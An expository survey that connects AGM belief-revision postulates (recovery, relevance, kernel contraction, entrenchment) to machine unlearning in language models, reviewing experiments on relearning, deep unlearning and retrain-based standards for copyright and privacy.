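The best-known counterexamples come from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A knowledgeable friend then tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, s ∨ d. She must also give up s and d, since each implies s ∨ d. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery then requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although her only evidence for them was the novel. This happens because recovery required her to keep the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter" when she gave up s ∨ d.

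In the other example, someone believes that George is a criminal and a mass murderer. New information leads her to give up the belief that he is a criminal, and therefore also the belief that he is a mass murderer. Recovery requires her to keep the conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". She then learns that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, she has to conclude that he is a mass murderer after all.

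Fermé discusses a version with numbers in which recovery produces a belief the agent never had. The agent believes that a number is divisible by 2 and by 6, gives up both beliefs, and then learns that the number is divisible by 8. Recovery restores the belief that it is divisible by 6, so the agent also comes to believe that it is divisible by 24.

David Makinson, one of the three founders of AGM theory, replied that such examples rely on information that a belief set does not contain, namely that the reader believed in the son only because of the book. Makinson held that recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, which records beliefs but not the reasons for them. Hansson answered that actual human beliefs always come with reasons, so it is no surprise that naked belief sets provide neither counterexamples to recovery nor confirming examples.

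The philosopher Stephen Glaister defended recovery differently in 2000, arguing that the examples are wrong about what the agent gives up. On this view, discovering that the book is a novel undermines everything the reader took from it, including the conditional about the son and the daughter. She should give up several sentences together, so the story is not a counterexample to a postulate about giving up one. This defence preserves recovery, but it requires someone to list all the sentences that depended on the book, which is the information about reasons that Makinson left out.

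A third reply uses possible worlds, the complete ways things could be. An agent's beliefs rule out some worlds and leave others open. To give up p, the agent must reopen some worlds in which p is false, and recovery requires that the agent reopen no others. Fermé finds it hard to say why an agent who is discarding p should start to consider more worlds in which p is true, but the Cleopatra case suggests a reason. Once the reader distrusts the book, she should consider it possible that Cleopatra had only a son, and in that world p is true because Cleopatra had a child.

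Makinson's defence does not carry over well to unlearning, because a request to forget often concerns a source. Suppose the novel is the data F that a model should forget. A model retrained from scratch without the novel would never have learned about the son, the daughter or the conditional that connects them to "Cleopatra had a child", so it would not infer that she had a son and a daughter if told that she had a child. The strict definition of unlearning is therefore consistent with Hansson's view of this case. It also resembles filtering, a condition that the logician André Fuhrmann proposed. Under filtering, an agent that removes a sentence from its belief base to give up p should also lose whatever it believed "just because" it held that sentence.

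### Recovery and belief bases

Recovery can fail for belief bases, which contain only the sentences an agent holds in their own right and so leave out the extra conditionals. Take the base {h, f, r}, in which h states that Xavier is Camila's husband, f that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and r that if both are true, then Wyatt is Camila's child (c). If the agent gives up c by dropping f, the base becomes {h, r}. Accepting c again makes it {h, r, c}, which does not imply f, because Wyatt could be Camila's child by another man. The conditional c→f would have restored f, but it was only a consequence of f and was lost when the agent dropped f.

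The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same point with a coin. An agent believes that the coin was tossed and that it landed heads. To consider how it would have landed if tossed, the agent removes the belief that it was tossed and then puts it back. On a belief set, recovery also brings back the belief that it landed heads, even though it could have landed tails. On a base that lists the toss and the result as separate beliefs, removing the first also removes the second, since a coin that landed heads must have been tossed. Putting the belief in the toss back then leaves the result open.

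A base still needs protection against needless losses, and Hansson proposed the relevance postulate to provide it. If the agent drops a sentence q from a base A when giving up p, there must be a set A′ such that

(A÷p) ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, p ∉ Cn(A′) and p ∈ Cn(A′ ∪ {q}).

In other words, there must be some set that includes everything the agent kept and that implies p only once q is added. Dropping f is allowed because {h, r} does not imply c but {h, r, f} does. If the base also contained "Paris is the capital of France", relevance would forbid the agent to drop it, because it never helps to imply c. Relevance is therefore stricter than recovery, which lets the agent drop the Paris belief as long as a conditional can restore it. It is also closer to locality, the requirement that unrelated answers stay the same after an edit. *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere* (Rocha and Wassermann, 2026) describes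 relevance as the main alternative to recovery for belief bases.

A weaker condition, core-retainment, also requires q to make a difference in some part of A, but that part need not include everything the agent kept. Although it is weaker, core-retainment still implies recovery on belief sets. Suppose an agent dropped p→q when giving up p. By core-retainment, there would be a belief set that does not contain p but implies p once p→q is added. By Peirce's law, no such set exists, so the agent must keep p→q.

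### Contraction of belief sets without recovery

Logicians have had to change the contraction itself to avoid recovery while keeping belief sets. Isaac Levi argued that an agent should minimize the loss of informational value, which may differ from the loss of information. The conditional about Cleopatra's children is information, but it has little value once the reader knows that it came from a novel. Levi therefore let the agent choose among more sets than the remainders, including smaller ones that lack such conditionals. Hansson and Erik Olsson later proved that Levi's contractions are exactly those that satisfy the other five basic postulates and leave K unchanged when p is a logical truth. The operation at the start of this section that throws everything away can easily be adjusted to meet these conditions, so only the agent's judgments of value can protect against needless loss.

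Hans Rott started from epistemic entrenchment, the ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. In the standard construction, an agent that gives up p keeps q if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Fermé notes that this comparison is hard to justify unless one already accepts recovery. Under Rott's simpler rule, the agent keeps q if q itself is more entrenched than p. The resulting operation, severe withdrawal, does not satisfy recovery, but it has a serious flaw. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one is no more entrenched than the other, so the agent loses it when giving up the other. For example, a scholar who believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of them makes her lose the other too. An unlearning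 method that behaved like this would fail locality tests.

Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested that a reasonable contraction lies somewhere between Rott's and the standard one. Fermé developed one such compromise, which satisfies recovery in some cases but not others. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without recovery as an open problem.

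Recovery also depends on a language rich enough to express the conditionals. Many practical systems use weaker logics, in which an agent cannot combine sentences freely with "or" and "not". *A Generalisation of AGM Contraction and Revision to Fragments of First-Order Logic* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) constructs contractions for a wide range of such logics and proves that they satisfy every AGM postulate except recovery. A database that holds only triplets and a fixed list of rules is similarly limited. It cannot record "if Wyatt is Camila's child, then his father is Xavier" after deleting the fact about his father.

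### Why editing tests cannot detect recovery

Makinson proved in 1987 that recovery makes no difference to revision. His result concerns withdrawals, the contractions that satisfy the five basic postulates other than recovery. An agent can build a revision from any withdrawal by the Levi identity, giving up the negation of the new sentence and then adding the sentence. For every withdrawal, exactly one contraction that also satisfies recovery produces the same revisions. Of all the withdrawals that produce those revisions, this contraction keeps the most beliefs.

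The reason is that recovery protects conditionals of the form p→q, and these follow from ¬p. Suppose that two agents give up c, the belief that Wyatt is Camila's child, along with f, the belief that Xavier is his father. They differ in only one respect, which is that the first agent keeps the conditional c→f and the second does not. Both then learn ¬c. Since c is now false, "if c, then f" is true whatever f states, so the second agent believes it too. The two agents have the same beliefs again. In general, if ÷ is a withdrawal, the matching contraction that satisfies recovery, written ÷′ here, is

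K÷′p = K ∩ ((K÷p) + ¬p).

It keeps each original belief that the agent would hold after going on to accept ¬p.

A test in which a developer replaces one fact with another cannot detect whether recovery holds, which is why none of the measurements suggested by the revision postulates corresponds to recovery. To detect it, the tester must remove a fact without replacing it, then put the fact back and see which other beliefs return. Reversing an edit doesn't help, because two agents whose contractions differ only on recovery have the same beliefs after the first edit, and if their contractions still differ only on recovery, they will also have the same beliefs after the second. Unlearning methods that train a model on wrong answers are also unsuitable because they supply a replacement.

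Violations of inclusion, the postulate that giving up a belief adds no new ones, are equally hard to detect in this way. Booth, Chopra and colleagues (2003), in *Belief Liberation (and Retraction)*, consider an agent who first hears that a sentence is false, later hears that it is true, and trusts the later report. If the agent gives up the later report, the earlier one may become believable again, so a contraction can add a belief. They point out that such contractions still produce revisions that satisfy the AGM postulates. A developer who tests only replaced facts would therefore also miss a model that fell back on an older answer when it lost the current one.

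### When removed facts return

The opposite judgments about whether information should return partly reflect different purposes. In *Beyond Retain and Forget Sets*, Hase treats unlearning as the part of belief revision in which an agent gives up an old belief, but he also asks whether it is instead about preventing leaks, resisting attacks or filtering content. A developer who erases personal data has to expect that someone will try to get it back, while an agent revising its own beliefs doesn't have to protect the ones it discards.

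The judgments also concern different events. Someone may teach the model the removed fact again. Other facts that were lost with it may return when it does. Removed facts may also return after training on something unrelated to them. Recovery directly requires only that the other facts lost with a removed fact return when that fact is restored.

Reteaching a removed fact will make the model know it again, however thorough the unlearning was. In AGM terms, p always belongs to K+p, whether or not recovery holds. Only the speed of relearning could be informative, and Deeb and Roger (2024) object in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that researchers who measure it usually lack a baseline. Without one, they can't tell whether the model relearned the fact quickly enough to show that it was hidden.

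A model retrained from scratch without the data provides such a baseline. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Llama 2 models made to forget some of these authors, by gradient ascent or by training to reply "I don't know", quickly regained the answers when trained on them again. A newer method, DareU, slowed this relearning but still fell short of full retraining. This suggests that all these methods left some trace of the data in the model, and that DareU left less.

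The closest evidence about lost companions comes from Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They made Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on this material and 65.5 percent on material it was meant to keep. The table shows both accuracies after unlearning and again after some further training.

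| Unlearning method | Material in the further training | Accuracy on removed material, before and after further training | Accuracy on retained material, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder gradient ascent, 100 requests | Removed material | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Stronger gradient ascent, 100 requests | Removed material | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Method that changes only influential weights | Half of the retained material | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |
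| Method that changes only influential weights | Unrelated material | 27.8% → 31.5% | 51.4% → 53.5% |

The first row looks very much like recovery. The milder gradient ascent destroyed almost everything the researchers measured, and training on the removed material alone brought back the retained material too. An AGM agent that used full meet contraction would likewise lose nearly all its beliefs along with p and regain them all when it added p back. The postulate permits this, but a developer would count it as a failure both because the model became useless and because the information was still there.

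The second row violates recovery, but it is no better as unlearning, because the damage was permanent and included everything the model should have kept. Accuracy straight after unlearning did not distinguish the two outcomes well, since it was very low in both, but the model's internal states did distinguish them. Xu, Yue and colleagues measured how far these states had moved from their original positions, averaged over the network's layers, and found a distance of about 12 after the milder treatment and about 133 after the stronger one. So in the reversible case, the model still had much of what it needed to process the material, even though it could no longer produce it.

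The researchers describe the last two rows as seemingly irreversible forgetting without catastrophic damage. "Seemingly" is accurate because the further training in these runs included none of the removed material. In their main experiments, as little as a tenth of the removed material was enough to restore performance. Performance on the retained material also fell by 10 to 14 percentage points at first.

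### Facts that return without being retaught

Deeb and Roger designed their test so that a recovered fact could only have come from the model itself. One of their data sets lists major events of the 20th century with their years. They made an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn the whole set, retrained it on four fifths of the questions, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened helps little in guessing the exact year of another, so they attributed correct answers on the remaining fifth to information that unlearning had hidden rather than removed.

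They report a recovery rate, which is unrelated to the recovery postulate. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the untaught questions after further training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. When unlearning reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent, the rate for facts the model had acquired in ordinary training was at least 88 percent with every method, so most of the information was still in the weights.

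The result was different for randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model shortly before the test. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. A control run confirmed that the birthdays could not be inferred from one another. A model that had never seen them was taught some and scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently added facts are more superficial and so easier to remove, though they tried only one such data set. If they are right, tests on invented facts, including the invented family in this report, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

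An agent that satisfies every AGM postulate could also fail this test. Let a be "the World Health Organization was founded in 1948" and b be "the *Titanic* sank in 1912". The agent can remove both at once by giving up "a or b", as the reader did with Cleopatra's children. Recovery requires it to keep the conditional "if a or b, then a", which is equivalent to b→a. When the agent later relearns the date of the *Titanic*, it also regains its belief about when the World Health Organization was founded. Reinhard Niederée pointed out this consequence of recovery in 1991. It holds for any two sentences, however unrelated, provided that the agent believed a.

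This is the clearest conflict between recovery and unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the answer to a question as removed only if a different answer would have left the weights the same, apart from chance. The conditional b→a does not meet that standard, because if the organization had been founded in 1949, the agent would have kept a conditional about 1949 instead. The order of removal matters, though. If the agent gives up a while still believing b, it must also give up b→a, because b and b→a together imply a. When it then gives up b, inclusion prevents it from adding b→a, so the date in a stays lost when b returns. There is no evidence that the Llama model stored such conditionals. Deeb and Roger's explanation is that unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, which the further training reversed.

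Facts can even return when the further training contains nothing that the model had forgotten. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a Llama 2 model forget 10 of the 200 invented authors in TOFU and then checked whether it could name them. Training it on questions of the same form about authors it had never forgotten brought the names back much more readily than training it on other facts about the same 10 authors, which did little. With gradient ascent, at one stage of unlearning, the questions about other authors restored some names after a few updates, while the other facts about the 10 authors restored none.

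No theory of contraction would predict this, because adding a sentence that an agent already believes leaves its beliefs unchanged. Relearning the name of a remembered author should therefore not restore the name of a forgotten one. The researchers found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is") and had affected the names less. When they varied the wording of the questions during unlearning, the names stayed suppressed in the same test, and the model gave better answers about the authors it was supposed to remember.

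According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), knowledge returns because existing unlearning methods mainly alter the dominant components of a model's internal states, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to the minor components last longer, and a method that targets them reduced the return of knowledge in several tests, including one on a data set called Years. But greater resistance to retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network, training it on some facts might not reveal the others.

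These experiments report averages over many questions, so they cannot show whether one belief brought back another. To test recovery directly, a researcher could use the invented family. They would make a model give up "Wyatt is Camila's child" without offering a replacement, check whether it had also lost "Wyatt's father is Xavier", reteach only the first fact, and ask about the second. A model that had never learned who Wyatt's father was would serve as the control. If only the model that had given up the belief then named Xavier, some trace of the fact must have survived. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer set out to remove. The fact's return repairs some of the damage if it was lost only as a side effect, as the founders of AGM theory intended, but it breaks the developer's promise if they had promised to erase that fact.

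## The view that a fact is given up only when nothing retained implies it

A model that no longer states a fact may still hold other facts that imply it. The success postulate for contraction rules this out. Wu and colleagues set the same requirement for unlearning and called the result deep unlearning. They took their idea of closure from database research, but their definition is a contraction of a belief base.

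### Deep unlearning as contraction

Let A be the set of facts that a model holds before unlearning, R a set of rules, and p the fact to remove. Ω(A, R) contains A and everything that the rules allow someone to deduce from it, in any number of steps. If an unlearning method removes the facts U, it has deeply unlearned p when

p ∉ Ω(A∖U, R)

where A∖U is what remains of A. If p itself is gone but still follows from A∖U, the unlearning is superficial. The definition does not require the model to draw the conclusion itself, since an attacker could extract the remaining facts and do the reasoning.

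Removing everything would satisfy this definition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set. This is a set U* whose removal makes p impossible to deduce, although p could still be deduced if only part of U* were removed.

A model might have memorized four facts about the same invented family: Wyatt is Camila's child (c), Wyatt's father is Xavier (f), Camila's husband is Xavier (h) and Xavier's wife is Camila (w). One rule derives c from f and h, and another derives h from w. A method can remove c in two minimal ways. It can also remove f, which leaves h and w, or it can also remove h and w, which leaves f. Removing only c and h is not enough, because w implies h, and h and f together imply c.

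Removing a minimal deep unlearning set U* from the base A always leaves a remainder, which is a subset of A that does not imply p but would if any more facts from A were added. This is because restoring any of the removed facts leaves fewer facts missing than U* contains, and p then follows again by the definition of a minimal set. Conversely, the facts missing from any remainder form a minimal deep unlearning set, for the same reason.

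This differs from the standard theory only in that the rules replace classical logic and cannot themselves be revised. Logicians have studied this arrangement in databases. *Dynamics of Belief* (2015) argues that practical uses of belief revision require some immutable beliefs and a belief state that is not closed under consequence. *An Abductive Framework for Horn Knowledge Base Dynamics* (2014) treats the immutable part as "defining a new logical system". In its example, a fixed rule derives each staff member's chair from the person's group and that group's chair, so a user can delete a derived fact only by deleting a stored one.

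Deleting exactly one minimal set, and so keeping a single remainder, is called maxichoice contraction. On belief sets it has the absurd result that an agent that goes on to accept "not p" acquires an opinion on every question, because for any sentence q, a remainder contains either "p or q" or "p or not q". The problem does not arise for a base of simple facts, which contains no such disjunctions.

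### Kernel contraction

Kernel contraction is another construction, which selects the beliefs to remove instead of the beliefs to keep. A p-kernel is a minimal set of beliefs that implies p. In the example, the c-kernels are {c}, {f, h} and {f, w}. An incision function selects at least one belief from every p-kernel, and kernel contraction removes the selected beliefs. Every p-kernel then lacks at least one belief, so the remaining beliefs together do not imply p.

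According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every partial meet contraction of a belief base is a kernel contraction, but not every kernel contraction is a partial meet contraction. For example, an incision function may select c, f and h, leaving only w. This cuts every kernel, but h did not need to be removed once f was gone. Partial meet contraction can keep h and w, keep f, or keep nothing, but it cannot keep only w. Such unnecessary losses violate the relevance postulate, so a developer who cares about locality should want the incision to be minimal.

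Wu and colleagues find minimal sets by a procedure that matches this construction closely:

1. Mark the target for removal.
2. Find every way of deducing the target by a single rule. For each way whose premises are all unmarked, pick a premise at random and mark it.
3. Do the same for each newly marked fact, since other facts may imply it in turn.
4. When no marked fact can be deduced from unmarked ones, go through the marked facts and restore any whose return would not make the target deducible.

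Steps 2 and 3 break every chain of deduction, and step 4 makes the incision minimal. Because the choices are random, repeating the procedure gives different minimal sets. It produced between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half of the facts in the data set.

Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* shows that a standard method for finding failed components in a circuit is nearly identical to a kernel operation. The description of the circuit stays fixed, and only the assumptions that particular components work can be retracted. Her incision function selects only from those assumptions whenever every kernel contains one. Unlearning with fixed rules has the same structure, with facts in place of the assumptions.

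However, treating the rule that derives c as fixed logic ignores the possibility that Xavier had Wyatt with someone else. Wu and colleagues list ten rules for deducing that one person is another's child, and two of them, read literally, count sons-in-law and daughters-in-law as children. If the experiment used these rules as printed, it sometimes required methods to remove facts that do not actually imply the target.

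### Recall and accuracy

An unlearning method rarely removes exactly one minimal set, so Wu and colleagues measure how close it comes. Recall compares the removed facts U with whichever minimal set they cover best:

Recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|, taken over all minimal sets U*

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows:

Accuracy = |(A∖U*)∖U| / |A∖U*|

A perfect method scores 1 on both. If recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced. If it could not be, U would block every deduction, and restoring U's unnecessary members one at a time would leave a minimal set contained in U, for which recall would be 1.

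Partial recall can therefore be misleading. A method that removes only c from the family scores 1/2, because it has removed half of {c, f}. If it also removes h, it scores 2/3, because it has removed two thirds of {c, h, w}. But c follows from f and w in both cases, so the higher score does not mean that an attacker can deduce less.

The experiment used 400 relationships among the invented relatives and 300 biographical facts about them, such as jobs and birthplaces, together with 48 rules. Wu and colleagues trained four models on the facts until they had memorized them, then tried to make each model forget one relationship at a time, for 55 relationships in all. Besides gradient ascent, they tested three methods:

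- Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the target less probable while limiting how far the model drifts from its original state.
- Task vector trains a copy of the model too heavily on the target and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy to adjust the probabilities of words as the model writes.

The table shows average accuracy when each method ran strongly enough to reach a recall of at least 0.8.

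| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. Even at the best result in the table, an accuracy of 0.77, the model lost about 160 of the other facts to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so the difficulty lay in removing what implied it. Accuracy fell more on other family relationships than on biographical facts. The three best methods worked better on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have a better grasp of how facts are related.

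The threshold of 0.8 is weaker than the success postulate. Some targets required the removal of more than ten facts, and a method could remove eight out of ten and still leave the target deducible. The postulate would also be easier to check than recall. Finding the best-matching minimal set can be computationally intractable, so Wu and colleagues search only a sample of these sets and may underestimate recall. A tester can check whether the target survives by applying the 48 rules to the remaining facts. The share of targets that can no longer be deduced would be more informative than average recall.

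### Support that falls short of proof

Real facts seldom come with a complete list of rules for deducing one from another. *Do LLMs Really Forget* therefore replaces deduction with a judge function f, which scores how strongly everything the model still knows, G, supports the target fact e. Unlearning succeeds if f(G, e) ≤ γ, where γ is a chosen limit.

The researchers took 200 target facts from YAGO3-10, a collection of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models about related facts and collected chains of up to three facts linking the target's subject to its object. They kept only facts that the model affirmed with enough confidence. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how surely someone could infer the target from those facts alone. Its ratings of 50 targets correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

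One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer affirmed this with confidence, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from those two facts. The two facts make the target likely but do not imply it, since an architect may work for a company without designing all its buildings. This test is stricter than the success postulate but less definite, because a more capable judge would infer more, so a method would have to remove more to pass.

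The main measure was the proportion by which unlearning lowered the judge's rating. In most cases, this score was at least 20 percent smaller when the judge was given the supporting facts than when it was given only the target. Some of the largest relative differences mean little because the method had barely worked to begin with. One score fell by 74 percent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. A more informative case is a version of NPO that left 94 percent of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Its score fell from 0.690 to 0.585, so the supporting facts undid some of the unlearning, but not most of it.

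Connections to other facts don't always help a fact survive unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured how entangled facts about Harry Potter and United States senators were with the rest of a model's knowledge. Before unlearning, models recalled the more entangled facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, the relationship reversed, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25. The negative correlations are weak, but they suggest that some methods disturb well-connected facts more than isolated ones. A test of deducibility is still necessary, because a fact the model no longer recalls may follow from facts it still recalls.

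### Cutting the supporting paths

If a deleted fact still follows from other facts the model retains, a developer can try to remove some of those too. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called DUMIC. For example, a model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the facts that Arthur is Ron's father and that Arthur is Ginny's father. If either of these is removed, the other no longer implies that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

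DUMIC first asks the model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about the people and things it mentions, and so on toward the object. It also looks for relevant names in the model's internal states that do not appear in its answers. A second model discards paths that do not support the target. Finally, DUMIC gives each remaining fact t a weight c(t), equal to the model's confidence in it, and finds the minimum cut, the set of facts C that breaks every path at the lowest total weight:

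C* = argmin Σ c(t), where the sum runs over the facts t in C

The model then unlearns these facts along with the target. If each path is a kernel, a minimum cut is a minimal incision that also accounts for the value of each fact. Finding the incision that removes the least total value is hard in general, but computers can find minimum cuts in graphs quickly.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using the 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels with the most supporting paths. Effectiveness is how much, on average, unlearning broke or weakened the paths. Local retention is the share of nearby, irrelevant questions on which the model's answer stayed the same. The table shows the results for NPO combined with ordinary training on material the model should keep.

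| Facts to unlearn | Effectiveness, Gemma | Local retention, Gemma | Effectiveness, Qwen | Local retention, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

Removing all the support worked almost perfectly on Gemma but destroyed most of the model's knowledge of nearby facts. With plain gradient ascent, the same policy gave a perfect effectiveness of 1.000 and a local retention of zero. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage. It worked well on Qwen but left much of the support in place on Gemma.

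The cut also required more training examples than unlearning the targets alone (236 instead of 100 on Qwen), which might have explained its advantage. When Wang and colleagues gave both approaches 236 examples, the cut was still more effective by 0.033 to 0.167 with all five unlearning methods they tried, although local retention was lower every time.

The results got worse as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, average effectiveness fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the search found fewer of the paths to the additional targets. A cut can only be relied on to break paths that the search has found, and the search was incomplete even for 100 targets. On Gemma, it kept 1,376 paths, compared with 2,794 for a search of a graph built from the novels, and found none for 7 percent of the targets.

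An average over paths can also hide one that survives. Targets in this study have roughly 30 supporting paths on average. If unlearning completely breaks 29 of a target's 30 paths and leaves the last untouched, the target scores 0.97 but can still be deduced from the remaining path. Wang and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning is stricter than their score, since it requires the confidence of every path to fall below a threshold. To test whether unlearning meets that definition, they would have to report the strongest surviving path for each target, or the share of targets with no surviving path.

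### Confidence and epistemic entrenchment

The weights in the minimum cut serve the same purpose as epistemic entrenchment, Gärdenfors's ordering of beliefs by usefulness. He proposed five postulates for this ordering, in which p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q.

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ s, then p ≤ s | The comparisons form a consistent ranking. |
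| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | A belief is never more entrenched than its consequences. |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q) | A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its parts. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for all q | Sentences the agent does not believe rank lowest. |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for all q, then p ∈ Cn(∅) | Only logical truths rank highest. |

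Contractions based on such an ordering are exactly the partial meet contractions that satisfy the two supplementary postulates as well as the six basic ones.

By dominance, "p and q" is at most as entrenched as either part, and by conjunctiveness it is at least as entrenched as one of them. It is therefore exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched part. Wang and colleagues likewise set a path's confidence equal to that of its least certain fact. The probability of a conjunction, however, can be lower than that of its less probable part. If two independent facts each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is 0.81.

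The minimum cut can give a different result from entrenchment because it adds weights. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 in f, that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and 0.5 in each of h and w, the two statements of Xavier's marriage to Camila. To block c, DUMIC can remove either f, with a weight of 0.95, or both h and w, with a total weight of 1.0. It removes f because that weight is smaller. An agent that gives up the least entrenched member of each kernel would remove h and w and keep f, the belief it holds most firmly. An entrenchment ordering only ranks beliefs, so it provides no way to compare the combined weight of two weak beliefs with the weight of a strong one.

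Confidence also differs from usefulness. A model may assign high confidence to a trivial detail and lower confidence to a fact that supports many others. Wang and colleagues use confidence, which they can measure, as a stand-in for the harm done by removing a fact, but they do not show that removing lower-confidence facts does less harm.

### The model retrained without the data

The main rival to this view is the strict definition of unlearning, under which an unlearned model should match one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, note that researchers treat this as the "gold standard". Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, defend it against methods that simply suppress an answer. They argue that if the remaining data still support the answer, a faithful method should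 leave that support in place.

They also prove a minimum distance between a suppressed model and this target. For a given question, let ρ be the probability that the retrained model gives one of the answers that a method suppresses, and let α < ρ be the highest probability that the method allows those answers. The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers, so the suppressed model is at least ρ − α from the retrained one. Suppose that a retrained model would infer that Wyatt is Camila's child and say so 60 percent of the time. If a method reduces this to 5 percent, the resulting model is at least 0.55 from the retrained model.

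So neither standard implies the other. The retrained model in this example can still infer c, so it has not deeply unlearned it. A model that has lost both c and f may pass the test of deep unlearning, but it does not match the retrained model, which would still retain f. The two standards agree when the data to be forgotten include at least one fact from every kernel and the retained data neither repeat nor imply those facts.

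The retrained-model standard has a difficulty of its own, which is that the order of training matters. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider two linear models trained on the same data sets in opposite orders, so that their weights differ by Δ₀. Both then unlearn the same n examples by gradient ascent. If X contains the inputs, y the correct outputs and η is the step size, each step adds (2η/n)Xᵀ(Xθ − y) to a model's weights θ. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y, so after t steps the difference is

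Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/n)XᵀX

The part of the difference that affects predictions on the forgotten examples grows at every step, and exponentially in the long run. Eventually at most one of the models can be close to any given retrained model.

Gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs long enough, so the theorem alone might not matter much in practice. But Yu and colleagues found the same divergence within a few steps in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four data sets in four different orders and then made it unlearn one of the data sets. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned that data set last. Deeb and Roger, by contrast, suspect that recently added facts are easier to remove, although they measured whether information came back, not how quickly it disappeared.

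The result means that the standard is incomplete until someone specifies the order of the imagined retraining. It does not show that the standard is unattainable, because it covers only methods that use nothing but the data to be forgotten. Deep unlearning does not require an order, because it depends only on which facts the model retains, but it does require a set of rules.

### Which standard suits which purpose

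For copyright, the retrained model is the better standard, because the complaint concerns the use of a work. Aslam and colleagues discuss artists who wanted their pictures removed from the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer retrained version 2.0 without sexually explicit images but kept the artists' work, so retraining was feasible and the company chose not to do it for the artists. A novelist could likewise ask for a model never trained on the novel. That model might still be able to state the plot because it was trained on reviews, and deep unlearning would go too far if it removed what the model had learned from those reviews.

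A privacy request can require either standard. Someone who objects only to a company's use of her medical file can ask for a model trained without it. If she wants the model not to reveal her diagnosis, training without the file may not be enough, because the diagnosis may follow from her prescriptions and the clinic she attends. Aslam and colleagues compare suppressing information to a state recording its citizens' movements and promising never to use the records. Citizens may reasonably object to the state having the records at all. The same objection applies to a model that has lost a diagnosis but kept everything needed to deduce it, so meeting her request requires deep unlearning.

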